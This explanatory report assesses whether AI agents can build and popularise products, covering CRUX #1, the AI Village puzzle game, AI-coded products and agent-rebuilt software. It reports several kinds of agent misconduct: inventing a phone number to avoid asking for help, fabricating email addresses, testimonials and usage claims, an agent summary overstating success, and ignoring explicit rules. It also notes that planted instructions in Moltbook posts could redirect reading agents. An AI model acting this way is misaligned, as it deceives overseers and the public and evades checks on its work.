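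The agent also made a mistake that the count of interventions does not reflect. It entered a made-up phone number on Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction. It had asked for help with the login details but not with the phone number. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers discovered the false number only when they reviewed the logs.

They suggest that their own instructions may have contributed. They had told the agent that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, and inventing a phone number avoided a request. A low count of interventions can therefore mean that an agent needed little help or that it made things up when it should have asked, so the count alone can overstate autonomy. A false phone number would also matter more outside a test, because Apple would have no working number for the people responsible for an app if users complained about it.

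The app mostly works, but its sound switch does nothing, and one of the screenshots on its App Store page has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers accepted both, so their approval shows that an app meets a minimum standard but not that it is good.

### What the run cost and what it left out

The run cost about $1,000 in model fees. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. OpenClaw normally wakes an agent every 30 minutes, but the researchers had shortened the interval to five, and each hour of waiting initially cost $35. At that rate, ten days would have cost $8,400.

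Partway through the wait, the agent changed how it worked without being told to. It gave the checks to subagents, which did not have to load everything in the main agent's working memory, and it kept shorter daily notes. The cost fell to $3 an hour. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown this useful change, but it only partly solved the problem. Checking a web page every five minutes hardly needs a language model, since a short script could do it for almost nothing. Kapoor and colleagues think that changes to the scaffold could have cut the total cost by a factor of ten.

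Apple accepted the app the first time, so the run did not test how an agent would handle a rejection. The agent would have had to work out what the reviewer objected to and fix it, or argue back if the reviewer was wrong. Kapoor and colleagues say agents might plausibly fail at this.

The run also did not test popularity. The researchers set out to get an app published, and they report no attempt to find users and no user count. An app with almost no first users can hardly spread, even if people would enjoy sharing it. CRUX #1 shows that an agent built an app and got it approved for publication, but leaves open whether an agent could find users or keep the app running for a year.

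### Publishing apps in bulk

CRUX #1 gives an actual cost for the strategy of making many attempts. The agent spent $25 on building and submitting an app, close to the illustrative cost of $20. The table again assumes that each app has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a hit, and it compares three costs per app: $25, the full $1,000, and the $100 it would take if a better scaffold cut that total by a factor of ten.

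| Number of apps | Chance of at least one hit | At $25 each | At $100 each | At $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | $25,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 10,000 | 63% | $250,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 30,000 | 95% | $750,000 | $3 million | $30 million |

Wordle sold for low seven figures. A hit of that value would easily pay for 10,000 apps at $25 each and roughly cover them at $100, but leave a large loss at $1,000. Whether the strategy makes money therefore depends heavily on the cost of waiting for Apple, which is the easiest cost to reduce because a publisher with thousands of apps could check on all of them at once.

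Human labour would be harder to remove. If each app needed five interventions of five minutes each, 10,000 apps would take about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work. Some of the interventions in CRUX #1 would not be needed for every app, because one login can serve many submissions. But Apple would still require someone to approve each release. At a minute each, the approvals would take 167 hours, or about a month of work for one person.

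The 1 in 10,000 figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It is only an assumption, and would be optimistic for apps that nobody promotes. Apple could also reject apps that resemble one another, and one rule change could stop the whole batch.

Kapoor and colleagues worried more about spam than about hit apps. A spammer may need only a few downloads from each app, and eight hours of one-time set-up is little work for someone who plans to submit thousands of apps. The researchers told Apple's product security team about the experiment four weeks before publishing it.

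### How the AI Village works

The AI Village did ask its agents to find users. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI can do, runs the project. Each agent has its own internet-connected computer, where it can click, type and run commands, and all the agents share a group chat. An outside observer wrote in Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village began with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 working eight hours a day. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* gives the June 2026 schedule as four hours every weekday. The organisers set each goal for one to three weeks, then usually replace it.

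How the agents' memory works affects the results. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so every 40 actions the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to remember. The agent then begins a new session with only those notes, according to the project's blog, AI Village. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to rewrite them. If it writes down a guess as a fact, it may later have no record that it was a guess.

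### A daily puzzle game with 25 visitors

In November 2025 the organisers gave the agents two weeks and the goal "Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle". The fullest account is on AI Digest's page of the same name. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the agents in the trial, wrote the page's summary, which appears with a warning that it may contain mistakes.

The organisers had chosen the type of product, and the agents chose the game. They considered putting historical events in order, matching colours and finding connections between places on a map. They settled on Connections Daily, in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. It was a copy of Connections, which the New York Times already published. Copying a popular game reduces the risk that people will dislike the idea, but gives them little reason to leave the original.

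An agent soon had a working version of the game on its own computer, but the agents didn't get it online until the fourth day. They first tried Netlify, a web-hosting service, where they had trouble logging in. They spent a whole day on a Chrome browser crash caused by the timing of an animation. Then, just as they launched, the game used up Netlify's free allowance and went offline, so they moved it to GitHub. According to the summary, the agents kept blaming the platforms for faults that were almost always their own, such as clicking on the wrong button. They also spent a lot of time waiting, despite repeated advice to do something else in the meantime.

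The agents started promoting the game in earnest on the eighth day, after more advice to stop waiting and make it popular. Over the last five days they sent between 120 and 150 emails to hospital wellness programmes, games journalists, schools and technology publications. They also found that GitHub was removing the link tags that recorded where each visitor came from, and fixed this by adding a slash to the links.

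On the last day, the agents discovered that the share button copied a player's result for pasting into a message but left out a link to the game, so it was useless for bringing in new players. They added the link at 1:01 pm and recorded the first visit through it about 50 minutes later. The final count was about 25 visitors, who stayed for just under three minutes on average.

The single visit through the new link is not enough to show that viral sharing worked, although the summary presents it as proof. The visitor may have been a player's friend or an agent testing the button, and the tag on the link would be the same in either case.

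### Emails to invented addresses

In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky, a human member of the AI Digest team, gives a much less favourable account of the same emails. Tekofsky reports that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, some for the game and some for an earlier goal of reducing poverty. They had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

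The summary gives very different figures. It counts all 60 emails to healthcare organisations as delivered and reports that 29 per cent of healthcare emails led to a click. But the agents could tell only that no email had bounced, which does not show that a person received it. The summary's figures also fit together poorly. A 29 per cent response to 60 emails would be about 17 clicks, but the summary attributes only 45 to 57 per cent of the traffic to email, which would be 11 to 14 of the 25 visitors. Some people may have clicked twice, or the figures may cover different days. Security software that opens links in incoming mail might also account for some of the clicks.

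Tekofsky's account is more reliable on delivery because she checked the emails and had no part in sending them. She also found that the Claude agents often overstated their success on other Village goals, which is a reason to distrust a favourable summary by one of the same models. The summary's unflattering details, such as the broken share button and the 25 visitors, are more credible because an agent that exaggerates its success would be unlikely to invent them.

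Many of the emails also contained false statements. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations across the country were using the game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials and player numbers. Tekofsky found that the agents were mostly truthful at first and began making false claims after five to ten emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sent only seven emails, all of them accurate. Tekofsky found no agent that stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie.

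False claims like these could harm a business more than a failed launch. A journalist who caught one would be unlikely to write about the game, and a company that advertised with invented testimonials could face legal action. The agents found most of their first users without the help of anyone else's audience, but they did so partly by sending unsolicited email, which AI Digest has since told them not to do.

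### What the missing link did to K

A result that a player pasted into a family chat served as an invitation, but it contained no link. Her relatives would have had to search for the game by name, and a search for Connections Daily could easily have led them to the New York Times. Until the last day, therefore, the share of invitations that people accepted must have been close to zero, and so must K.

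Adding the link sooner would probably not have made the game popular, though. If the 25 visitors were all first users and K had been 0.5, the game would have ended up with 50 players. With a K of 0.769, the highest of the campaigns that Watts and Peretti tracked, it would have had 108. Reaching 10,000 players from 25 first users would take a K of 0.9975. The broken button was also easier to fix than the shortage of first users, since cold emails were a poor way to find more.

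The low number of visitors is weak evidence that the game was bad, because Wordle also had few players at first and the Village stopped counting within two weeks. How the agents worked is more informative. They promoted the game for several days before they noticed that its share button left out the link. They would have seen the problem at once if they had finished a puzzle and sent the result to someone.

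The sound switch in the breathing app has a similar defect. In each trial the agents completed a long technical process and left a fault that a minute of ordinary use would have revealed. Wardle, by contrast, improved Wordle by paying attention to how other people reacted to it, which required little programming. Requiring an agent to use its own product before release might catch dead switches and missing links, but it would help less in deciding whether a puzzle is enjoyable.

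### Later trials

The Village agents ran on models from 2025, and a newer model might avoid many of their mistakes. In their survey, Kapoor and colleagues note that agents from late 2025 already invented fewer facts and got stuck in fewer unproductive loops than earlier ones. The agent in CRUX #1 ran on a newer model than the agents that made the puzzle game, and it dealt with logins, forms and web hosting in 45 minutes, while the Village agents took four days to put a game online. This comparison is loose, because the Princeton team had set up the accounts in advance and rehearsed twice.

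In a later CRUX run, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents took on the central questions of high-quality papers that had not yet appeared, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they had poor judgement about what would be good enough to publish, responded unimaginatively when a research design had flaws, and were bad at abandoning dead ends. They also managed their resources badly and drifted from their instructions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology, members of the team report, for example, that the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring and strict limits on the paper's length.

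That run had no product or users, so it is only indirect evidence about launches. An agent has to judge when its work is good enough whether it is making an app or writing a paper, and the breathing app and the puzzle game were both released with obvious faults. But expert readers can explain what is wrong with a research paper, while most people who dislike an app just close it, so an agent with poor judgement would get less help from an app's users.

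These trials don't show how well newer models would find users. The App Store run did not count users, and the only one of these trials that counted them used models from 2025. AI Digest has kept the Village running in 2026 with newer models, and a later Village goal or another group's trial may have included a product launch.

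## Popular products that people built with AI-written code

Several products with many users consist mostly of AI-written code. In the best-known cases, people chose what to build and directed the AI. These products are good evidence that AI can write the code of popular software, but it is harder to tell how much of their popularity came from the makers' skill or from an audience they already had.

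### OpenClaw: one experienced programmer and his agents

OpenClaw, the scaffold behind the breathing app in CRUX #1, is one of these products. This free, open-source software turns a language model into a personal assistant that can manage a calendar, summarise email and send reminders. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 and renamed it several times. According to *Agents Unleashed*, it became popular in late January 2026, after a post about it on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. Fortune (2026) reported a peak of 2 million visitors in one week. By early February, OpenClaw had over 145,000 stars on GitHub, a record. United Nations University later reported 247,000 stars.

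People can star a project without using it, so these figures don't show how many people ran the software. *Agents Unleashed* also mentions millions of installations within a few days. That is hard to reconcile with 2 million visitors, since nearly all of them would have had to install a program that takes some technical skill to set up. OpenClaw was popular, but its number of regular users is uncertain.

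Steinberger relied on agents for most of the programming. The Pragmatic Engineer, which interviewed him, describes a workflow in which agents test their code and use the results to correct it. According to podcast interview notes in StationLM's *OpenClaw*, he said he doesn't read "the boring parts of code" because most software just moves data from one shape to another. Rentier Digital's *7 Counterintuitive Dev Habits From the Creator of OpenClaw* credits him with 6,600 commits, or saved changes to the code, in January 2026. If that count is right, he averaged about 213 a day, or one every four and a half minutes of a 16-hour day, which is too many for him to have studied each one closely.

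But he was already an expert who had built PSPDFKit, which makes tools for developers, into a global business, so he could judge which parts of the code were safe to skip and what other programmers might want. He also had outside help, because OpenClaw is an open-source project that others can contribute to. OpenClaw is therefore much better evidence of what agents do for an expert than of what they would do for a novice or by themselves.

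OpenClaw is also the strongest of these examples of a product becoming popular without a company's brand. It was relatively unknown for about two months, as Wordle was on a smaller scale, and then spread quickly. It is unclear how much of this growth was viral, because press coverage and the launch of Moltbook, a website for agents, also brought it attention. In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI, and Rentier Digital reported that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open-source.

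### Moltbook: a working website with an open database

Moltbook is a social network, similar to Reddit, where AI agents post and reply to one another. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, who runs the company Octane AI, said he had a vision for the technical architecture and "didn't write a single line of code". This practice of describing software for AI to write is called vibe coding.

The security company Wiz examined the site soon after it became popular. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the company's researchers say they browsed the site as ordinary users would and within minutes found a key that let anyone read and change the entire production database.

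Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. Its Supabase key was in the part of the website's code that runs in each visitor's browser, where the visitor can read it. Many sites do this safely by using Row Level Security, a set of database rules that limit which records each user can see or alter. According to SecurityBrief UK, Moltbook had not turned these rules on, so anyone with the key could see or alter every record.

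Moltbook's database exposed about 4.75 million records to anyone who found it, according to Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails*. The records included 1.5 million tokens that would each let an intruder post as a particular agent, more than 35,000 email addresses of the agents' owners, and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations contained keys to the owners' OpenAI accounts, which an intruder could have used to run up charges on those accounts.

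An intruder could also have edited a popular Moltbook post to include instructions for every agent that read it. This was dangerous because some of the agents could open their owners' email or files. Wiz found that it could still change posts after Schlicht's first fix, and he secured the database only after further work.

Schlicht said he had written no code, which leaves open whether anyone had read it. If someone did review it, they missed that a basic protection was absent. This fault was harder to notice than the missing link in the AI Village's puzzle game, because Moltbook would have looked normal to its users. To find it, someone had to know that the database needed rules and check whether it had them.

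The case shows that a product can attract a large audience before anyone has checked whether it is safe. Vibe coding makes this easier because the founder may not know what to check. The case doesn't show that AI-written code is less secure than other code, because human programmers make the same mistake, and an agent might have found the fault if Schlicht had asked it to look for security problems.

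### OpenAI's Sora for Android

Sora was an OpenAI app that made short videos from written descriptions. The company launched it on iPhones on 30 September 2025, then had four engineers build an Android version with Codex, its coding agent. In *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days*, Hum and Marsan (2025) estimate that Codex wrote 85 per cent of the Android version. They work for OpenAI, which sells Codex, but they are unusually specific about what Codex could not do.

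The engineers designed the app's structure and wrote the login and basic networking code themselves. They then built a few complete features for Codex to imitate. Asking Codex to build a settings screen gave unreliable results, but it did much better when they told it to follow a particular existing screen. For larger changes, they had Codex explain how the relevant code worked, corrected its explanation, and agreed on a written plan with it before it started.

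They also tried giving Codex the iPhone code and telling it to build the whole Android app. The result technically worked, but the product was poor and the code was unreliable, so they quickly gave up on this approach. This was the closest they came to having Codex work autonomously. They used a model from late 2025, and a newer one might do better.

Codex could not run the app on a phone, so it could not tell when scrolling felt wrong or a sequence of screens was confusing. The engineers checked for these problems, while Codex wrote many of the automated tests. The engineers often ran several Codex sessions at once and always had something waiting for review. Their decisions and feedback had become the bottleneck, as Gans and Goldfarb's model would predict.

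The 85 per cent figure also leaves out work OpenAI had done earlier. The iPhone app already contained the main decisions about what Sora should do, and Codex could translate much of its logic into Android's programming language. A team starting from only an idea would have had far more to decide.

### How much of the uptake came from the brand

Sora reached first place in Google's Play Store on the day its Android version came out. Appfigures, an analytics firm, estimated that it was downloaded about 470,000 times that day, according to Vice. Some of the people who downloaded it had registered in advance, and Hum and Marsan say registrations were already growing when OpenAI had only a small internal prototype. That early demand can't have depended on the quality of the code, most of which hadn't been written yet.

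Sora's iPhone app came out first and passed a million downloads in five days, although people needed an invitation to use it. First-day downloads on Android were more than four times those on iPhones, but BusinessGhana's *Sora saw half a million installs* points out that the two launches are not comparable. The iPhone app launched only in the United States and Canada, while the Android app launched in seven countries, after OpenAI had dropped the invitation requirement in its main markets.

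OpenAI needed no sharing among Android users to reach 470,000 users that first day, but an unknown developer would have needed a great deal. If 25 people try a product at launch, as with Connections Daily, and K stays below 1, the product needs a K of 0.99995 to reach the same number.

But the brand did not keep people using Sora. Appfigures estimated that downloads fell from a peak of more than 3 million in November 2025 to about 1.1 million by February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, daily users peaked at around a million shortly after the mobile launch and soon fell by more than half, and Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026 (Engadget, *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026) and ended the service the following month.

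Poor Android code is unlikely to have caused the decline. Hum and Marsan report a crash-free rate of 99.9 per cent, and people were losing interest in the whole service. A team can therefore use AI to build a sound app quickly and still find that few people want it after the first weeks.

Anthropic's Claude Cowork, released as a preview in January 2026, depended even more directly on an existing audience. Cowork carries out office tasks on a user's computer, such as turning screenshots into a spreadsheet. At first, only Max plan subscribers with a Mac could use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026). Its first users were therefore all paying Anthropic already, and anyone who heard about Cowork from a friend needed the same subscription and a Mac, which would have kept K low. Axios called the tool viral but gave no number of users, so the word may describe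 how many people talked about it rather than how many used it.

### Base44: a sole owner with a few employees

Maor Shlomo, an Israeli developer, founded Base44, a service that builds an app from a written description. He was its sole shareholder and took no outside investment. The website builder Wix bought the company in June 2025 for $80 million, with further payments if it met certain targets. *Wix acquires AI coding startup Base44 for $80M* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that Base44 had 250,000 users after six months. SiliconANGLE (2025) had reported more than 20,000 in March, so the number of users was doubling roughly every 25 days.

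Shlomo had employees when he sold Base44, although people discussed the sale as a sign of what one person could do with AI. Çelebi says there were eight, while Globes' *Wix acquires Israeli vibe coding co Base44* reported six, all of whom had joined the month before. If Globes is right, Shlomo found many of his users before he had any staff, but he may have paid contractors.

Bort reports in *Six-month-old, solo-owned vibe coder Base44 sells to Wix for $80M cash* that $25 million of the price went to the employees as a bonus for staying. Wix evidently thought the product still needed people to run it. Shlomo told Calcalist that Wix was probably the only company that could help Base44 grow and distribute its product worldwide without slowing it down.

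Base44 is weaker evidence about AI-written code than its reputation suggests. Its customers used AI to make apps, but we can't infer from that how much of Base44's own code AI wrote. The table compares Base44 with the other four products.

| Product | Idea | Code | Testing | Audience or brand at the start | Uptake | Who ran it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Steinberger | Mostly agents, under his direction | Automated tests, with Steinberger reading some of the code | His reputation among programmers, but no company brand | 2 million visitors in a week; over 145,000 GitHub stars by early February 2026 | Steinberger, with a planned move to a foundation |
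| Moltbook | Schlicht | AI, by his account all of it | Not known; Wiz found the open database after launch | Interest in OpenClaw | 1.5 million agent tokens, but only about 35,000 owners' email addresses | Schlicht, at the time of the exposure |
| Sora for Android | OpenAI, which already had an iPhone app | About 85% Codex, the rest four engineers | Codex wrote automated tests; engineers tried the app on phones | OpenAI's brand, the iPhone app and advance registrations | About 470,000 downloads on the first day | OpenAI, until it closed Sora in April 2026 |
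| Claude Cowork | Anthropic staff | Claude Code, all or nearly all | Not known before the preview; staff then asked users for feedback | Anthropic's brand and its Max subscribers | No user count at launch | Anthropic |
| Base44 | Shlomo | AI's share not known | Not known | A new company with no outside investment | 10,000 users in three weeks; 250,000 in six months | Wix |

### Medvi: two employees and many suppliers

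The most prominent claim of a nearly one-person company in 2026 was about Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. In early April the New York Times described it as a $1.8 billion company with two employees. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* recounts that several outlets then treated this as fulfilling a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of a one-person billion-dollar company. The figure was Medvi's expected revenue, not what a buyer would pay for the company, and much of a retailer's revenue goes to its suppliers.

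Medvi's suppliers do most of the medical work. Futurism's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* calls the company a marketing wrapper for telehealth companies, which prescribe the drugs and fulfil the orders. Pharmacies prepare the drugs. Keeler (2026), in *The MEDVi Files*, describes lawsuits that connect Medvi with one such telehealth company, OpenLoop, and with affiliate marketers, who earn a commission for sending customers to a seller. OpenLoop (2026) says more than 300 organisations use its services, and it offers a platform on which a brand can set up its own online clinic.

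In Coase's terms, Medvi buys services on the market that a traditional clinic would organise internally. Its headcount of two reflects how little of the work it does in-house. The people behind an order also include clinicians, pharmacists and affiliates, as well as the other staff of the companies that employ them. AI may well have helped two people manage these suppliers, but it did not replace them.

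Medvi's marketing also used invented people. Futurism found AI-generated pictures of patients on its website, along with the name and likeness of a real practitioner who said he had nothing to do with the company. Drug Discovery and Development found advertisements by apparently invented doctors, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore", and several of them used identical scripts. Medvi's founder, Matthew Gallagher, said he had only recently become aware of such advertisements and had since prohibited them.

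Medvi advertised so heavily that its sales are poor evidence of viral growth. A search of Meta's advertising library on 3 April returned more than 5,000 active advertisements for the company, according to Moneywise, and the number fell to 2,800 after press reports. Gallagher said that "maybe 30%" of the advertising went through affiliates, which would mean that Medvi placed most of it directly, although affiliates may have placed a disproportionate share of the advertisements with fake doctors.

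Medvi and its critics also disagree about who was responsible. In February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration, the American drugs regulator, sent a warning letter addressed to Medvi LLC about misleading images and claims on the website medvi.io. Gallagher said that an affiliate ran that site, that his own was medvi.org, and that his company had never received a letter from the regulator. Futurism had earlier seen medvi.io direct customers to an email address at medvi.org. It asked Gallagher whether Medvi LLC was his company and got no answer. The regulator had sent similar letters to dozens of other companies. But the dispute illustrates how hard it can be to establish who did something wrong when a business buys in most of its work.

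### Claims that agents did the work alone

Moltbook's appeal came from the idea that only agents used it. Observers were fascinated by posts in which agents wrote manifestos and discussed consciousness. Wiz found that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

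The exposed records support him. If each of the 35,000 email addresses belonged to a different owner, the 1.5 million tokens represent about 43 agents per owner. The token count is a poor measure of popularity because one person could register hundreds of agents in an afternoon. Readers also cannot tell from a strange post whether an agent came up with it, followed its owner's instructions, or had nothing to do with it.

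Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that the agent had written "all" of Cowork. In The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code*, he says "pretty much" all, and Fortune (2026) reported that his team had built it "largely" with the tool. These accounts differ little on how much of the code Claude Code wrote.

They are even weaker evidence of autonomy, because the staff did a lot besides coding. Felix Rieseberg, who worked on Cowork, told Axios that the team described what it needed, let Claude write it, and steered. The team spent more time on product and architecture decisions than on writing individual lines of code. The Decoder adds that the team had explored ideas and built prototypes before the week and a half that Anthropic counts as development time.

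Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, published gstack, a set-up for Claude Code, in 2026. United Nations University describes it as a virtual engineering organisation with 15 AI roles, including a chief executive, a designer and a security officer. Each role is a set of written instructions that takes effect only when a person types a command, so the "chief executive" has no standing authority over the business.

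Tan's team reportedly used these tools to produce 600,000 lines of code in two months, or about 10,000 a day. Someone reading 400 lines an hour would need 25 hours to read one day's output. If the team didn't read most of the code, they were relying on automated checks or other agents to catch mistakes. The amount of code doesn't show that the software had users or that people had stopped directing the work.

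Claims like these would be easier to assess if makers recorded their own contributions as carefully as Kapoor and colleagues did for CRUX #1. Hum and Marsan describe their work on Sora at length, but they don't count how often Codex would have gone wrong without them.

### The failures that go unreported

As with Wordle, these products became known because they succeeded, so they don't show how often such projects succeed. For example, five famous products would mean a success rate of 1 in 1,000 if 5,000 people had released AI-written software in the same period, but 1 in 100,000 if 500,000 people had.

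The five are also unusual because each is an AI product. Their first users were mostly people who already followed AI, and journalists had a ready reason to write about AI-made software for using AI. A booking system for dentists might be just as well built and get no coverage. Medvi, which sold something unrelated to AI, needed thousands of advertisements.

The cases also don't show how much difference AI made. Hum and Marsan say that an app like Sora would normally take many engineers several months, which is plausible, but OpenAI did not have another team build it without Codex for comparison. Nobody can know whether OpenClaw would have become popular if Steinberger had written it by hand and released it a year later. The market was changing every month, so speed may have mattered a great deal.

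Much of the information comes from companies that benefit when AI gets the credit. OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code, so both have reason to publicise their best projects and keep quiet about abandoned ones. Reporters also tend to write about a product when it launches. Someone who read only about Sora's first day on Android would have expected its success to last, but it didn't.

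Some failures stay hidden even in products that people consider successful. People learned that Moltbook's database was open because Wiz looked for the fault while the site was famous. A vibe-coded app with a few hundred users could have the same fault for years without any researcher looking for it.

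## Trials in which agents rebuilt software made by large teams

In the first half of 2026, four projects tested whether agents could reproduce the kind of program that normally takes a team of engineers years. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. Carlini, who wrote the report, wanted the compiler to be good enough to build Linux, the operating system on most servers. Cursor, a company that sells a programming tool, had agents write a web browser. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner, an engineering manager at the website hosting and security company Cloudflare, explains how he used AI to copy a popular framework for making websites. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript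 outside a browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust.

| Project | Agents and time | Cost in model fees | What people did | Result | Known defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 at once for two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Carlini wrote the tests and scaffold, and added tests when he saw mistakes | 100,000 lines of code; builds Linux for three types of processor | Produces slow programs; relies on another compiler for part of Linux |
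| Cursor's browser | Hundreds at once for a week | Not published | Engineers designed how the agents worked together; Cursor reports no human help during the week | At least a million lines; displays web pages | Its chief executive said only that it "kind of works" |
| Next.js rebuild | Over 800 sessions in under a week | About $1,100 | Faulkner planned the design, set each task and corrected errors | Covers 94% of the Next.js interface | Experimental; could not prepare pages in advance at launch |
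| Bun port | Up to 64 at once for 11 days | About $165,000 | Sumner planned the port, watched the agents and changed their instructions | 535,496 lines of Zig rewritten in Rust; passes Bun's whole test suite | 19 new bugs, which the team has fixed |

These are the companies' own accounts. Anthropic sells the model used to build the compiler and owns Bun, Cursor sells coding agents, and Cloudflare's version of Next.js makes websites easier to host on Cloudflare.

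Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port. If each cost $250,000 a year, the agents did the work for 22 per cent of the cost and in 3 per cent of the time. This comparison leaves out Sumner's own time and the cost of writing Bun's tests, which already existed.

### The compiler and its tests

Carlini's scaffold ran each agent in an endless loop, with no agent in charge of the others. An agent picked a problem, claimed it by writing a small text file, fixed it and merged the result with the other agents' work. The loop then started a new session, in which the agent's only record of earlier work was the code and notes.

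This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Building Linux was harder because it is one enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a free compiler that people have developed for decades. He had GCC compile most of the Linux files and the agents' compiler compile the rest. If Linux then ran, the faulty file was not among those the agents' compiler had compiled. If one file in 1,000 causes a crash, halving the group of suspect files each time finds it in about ten rounds, and agents working on different groups can find different bugs. This method required a finished compiler to correct the one the agents wrote.

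The finished compiler can build several large programs besides Linux and passes 99 per cent of the tests in most standard collections. But the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. On ordinary PC processors, it also relies on GCC to produce the code for the first stage of starting Linux, because its own version came to over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32.

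InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) correctly includes "almost" in its title. Carlini did not supervise each step, but he put most of his effort into tests and feedback, which he changed during the run. He also gave the project to earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a working compiler that could not compile any large real program, while the next version, Opus 4.6, wrote one that compiled Linux.

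### Cursor's browser and its audience

Cursor organised its agents more like a company. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) reports that planners and sub-planners divided the work into tasks, other agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, announced the browser on 14 January 2026. Code Mastery Centre's *Cursor's Ambitious AI Project* (2026) reports that he put its length at more than 3 million lines, while the Cursor post that Willison quotes gives over a million. Neither figure shows how well the browser works, and an agent that repeats itself will write more lines.

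Cursor's post also mentions trillions of tokens. Sumner's port of Bun used about 79 billion tokens, most of them discounted because the model had already processed the text. The average price was $2.10 per million, so a trillion tokens would cost $2.1 million at that rate. Cursor used a different model and may have paid much less, but its browser probably still cost far more than the other three projects.

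The announcement of the browser, which Cursor built as a research project, drew over 6 million views. The browser itself did not go viral, and there is no comparable figure for how many people use it. Reading a post takes a few seconds, while changing browsers means giving up one that already works, so interest in how agents made a product is weak evidence of demand for it.

The experiment also depended on Cursor's custom scaffold. Cursor later wrote that it had built the scaffold because the models had failed in predictable ways on long tasks.

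### Human direction in the Next.js and Bun projects

Faulkner directed the project himself. He spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, then gave it one task at a time. He merged the code when the tests passed and gave Claude the error messages when they failed. Claude sometimes wrote plausible code that did not behave like Next.js, and Faulkner had to correct it regularly. He also decided what to build first and when to abandon an approach.

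Faulkner also built on existing work. Vite, an existing tool, already handled some of the hardest parts of turning source code into a website. His team copied tests from the Next.js project, and Claude already had detailed information about the framework because so much has been written about it publicly.

A copy that covers 94 per cent of an interface can still leave many websites broken. If a site used 20 randomly chosen features, the chance that the copy had all of them would be 29 per cent (0.94²⁰). The real chance is probably higher, because most sites mainly use common features, which the copy is more likely to have.

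Sumner wanted to move Bun to Rust because of persistent crashes and memory leaks. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves and sometimes forget or do it twice. Rust releases most memory automatically and rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

He first spent about three hours working with Claude on rules for the translation, then tried them on three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. When he moved on to all the files, the agents began undoing one another's work within two minutes, so he banned the commands responsible. In each of about 50 automated workflows, some agents wrote code and others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the proposed change and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

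When Sumner noticed a recurring problem, he changed the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when agents started adding long comments to justify awkward workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. The problem stopped within hours.

Bun was by far the largest program of known size that the agents reproduced, but they could read the original code, so they did not have to decide what the program should do or how to organise it. Bun was also not originally the work of a large team, since Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year.

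### What an existing program provides

In these projects, agents could check much of their work against something that already existed. They could check the compiler against GCC and its tests, the Next.js copy against the original framework's tests, and Bun against a test suite with more than a million checks. For Cursor's browser, they could use web standards, which describe in detail how a browser should handle a page.

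Suppose an agent has to rebuild a program that splits restaurant bills. The old program divides £100 between three people as £33.34, £33.33 and £33.33, but the agent's version gives £33.33 three times. The agent can see that a penny is missing, correct the rounding and try another bill. It can repeat this thousands of times without asking anyone.

Suppose an agent is asked to build a new app that flatmates will like using to share their costs. It has to decide whether someone who was away for a month should pay a full share of the internet bill, and whether the app should remind a person who owes £4. It has no existing program to consult, and the right answers depend on how flatmates feel about money and each other. The agent can write a test to check that a reminder goes out after three days, but passing it only shows that the app does what the agent guessed people would want.

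The share button in the AI Village's puzzle game shared results without a link. It would still have passed a test of this kind, because nobody had written down that the result should include one.

An existing test suite also provides the independent checking that long projects need, because tests people wrote years earlier are not based on the model's misunderstandings. Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

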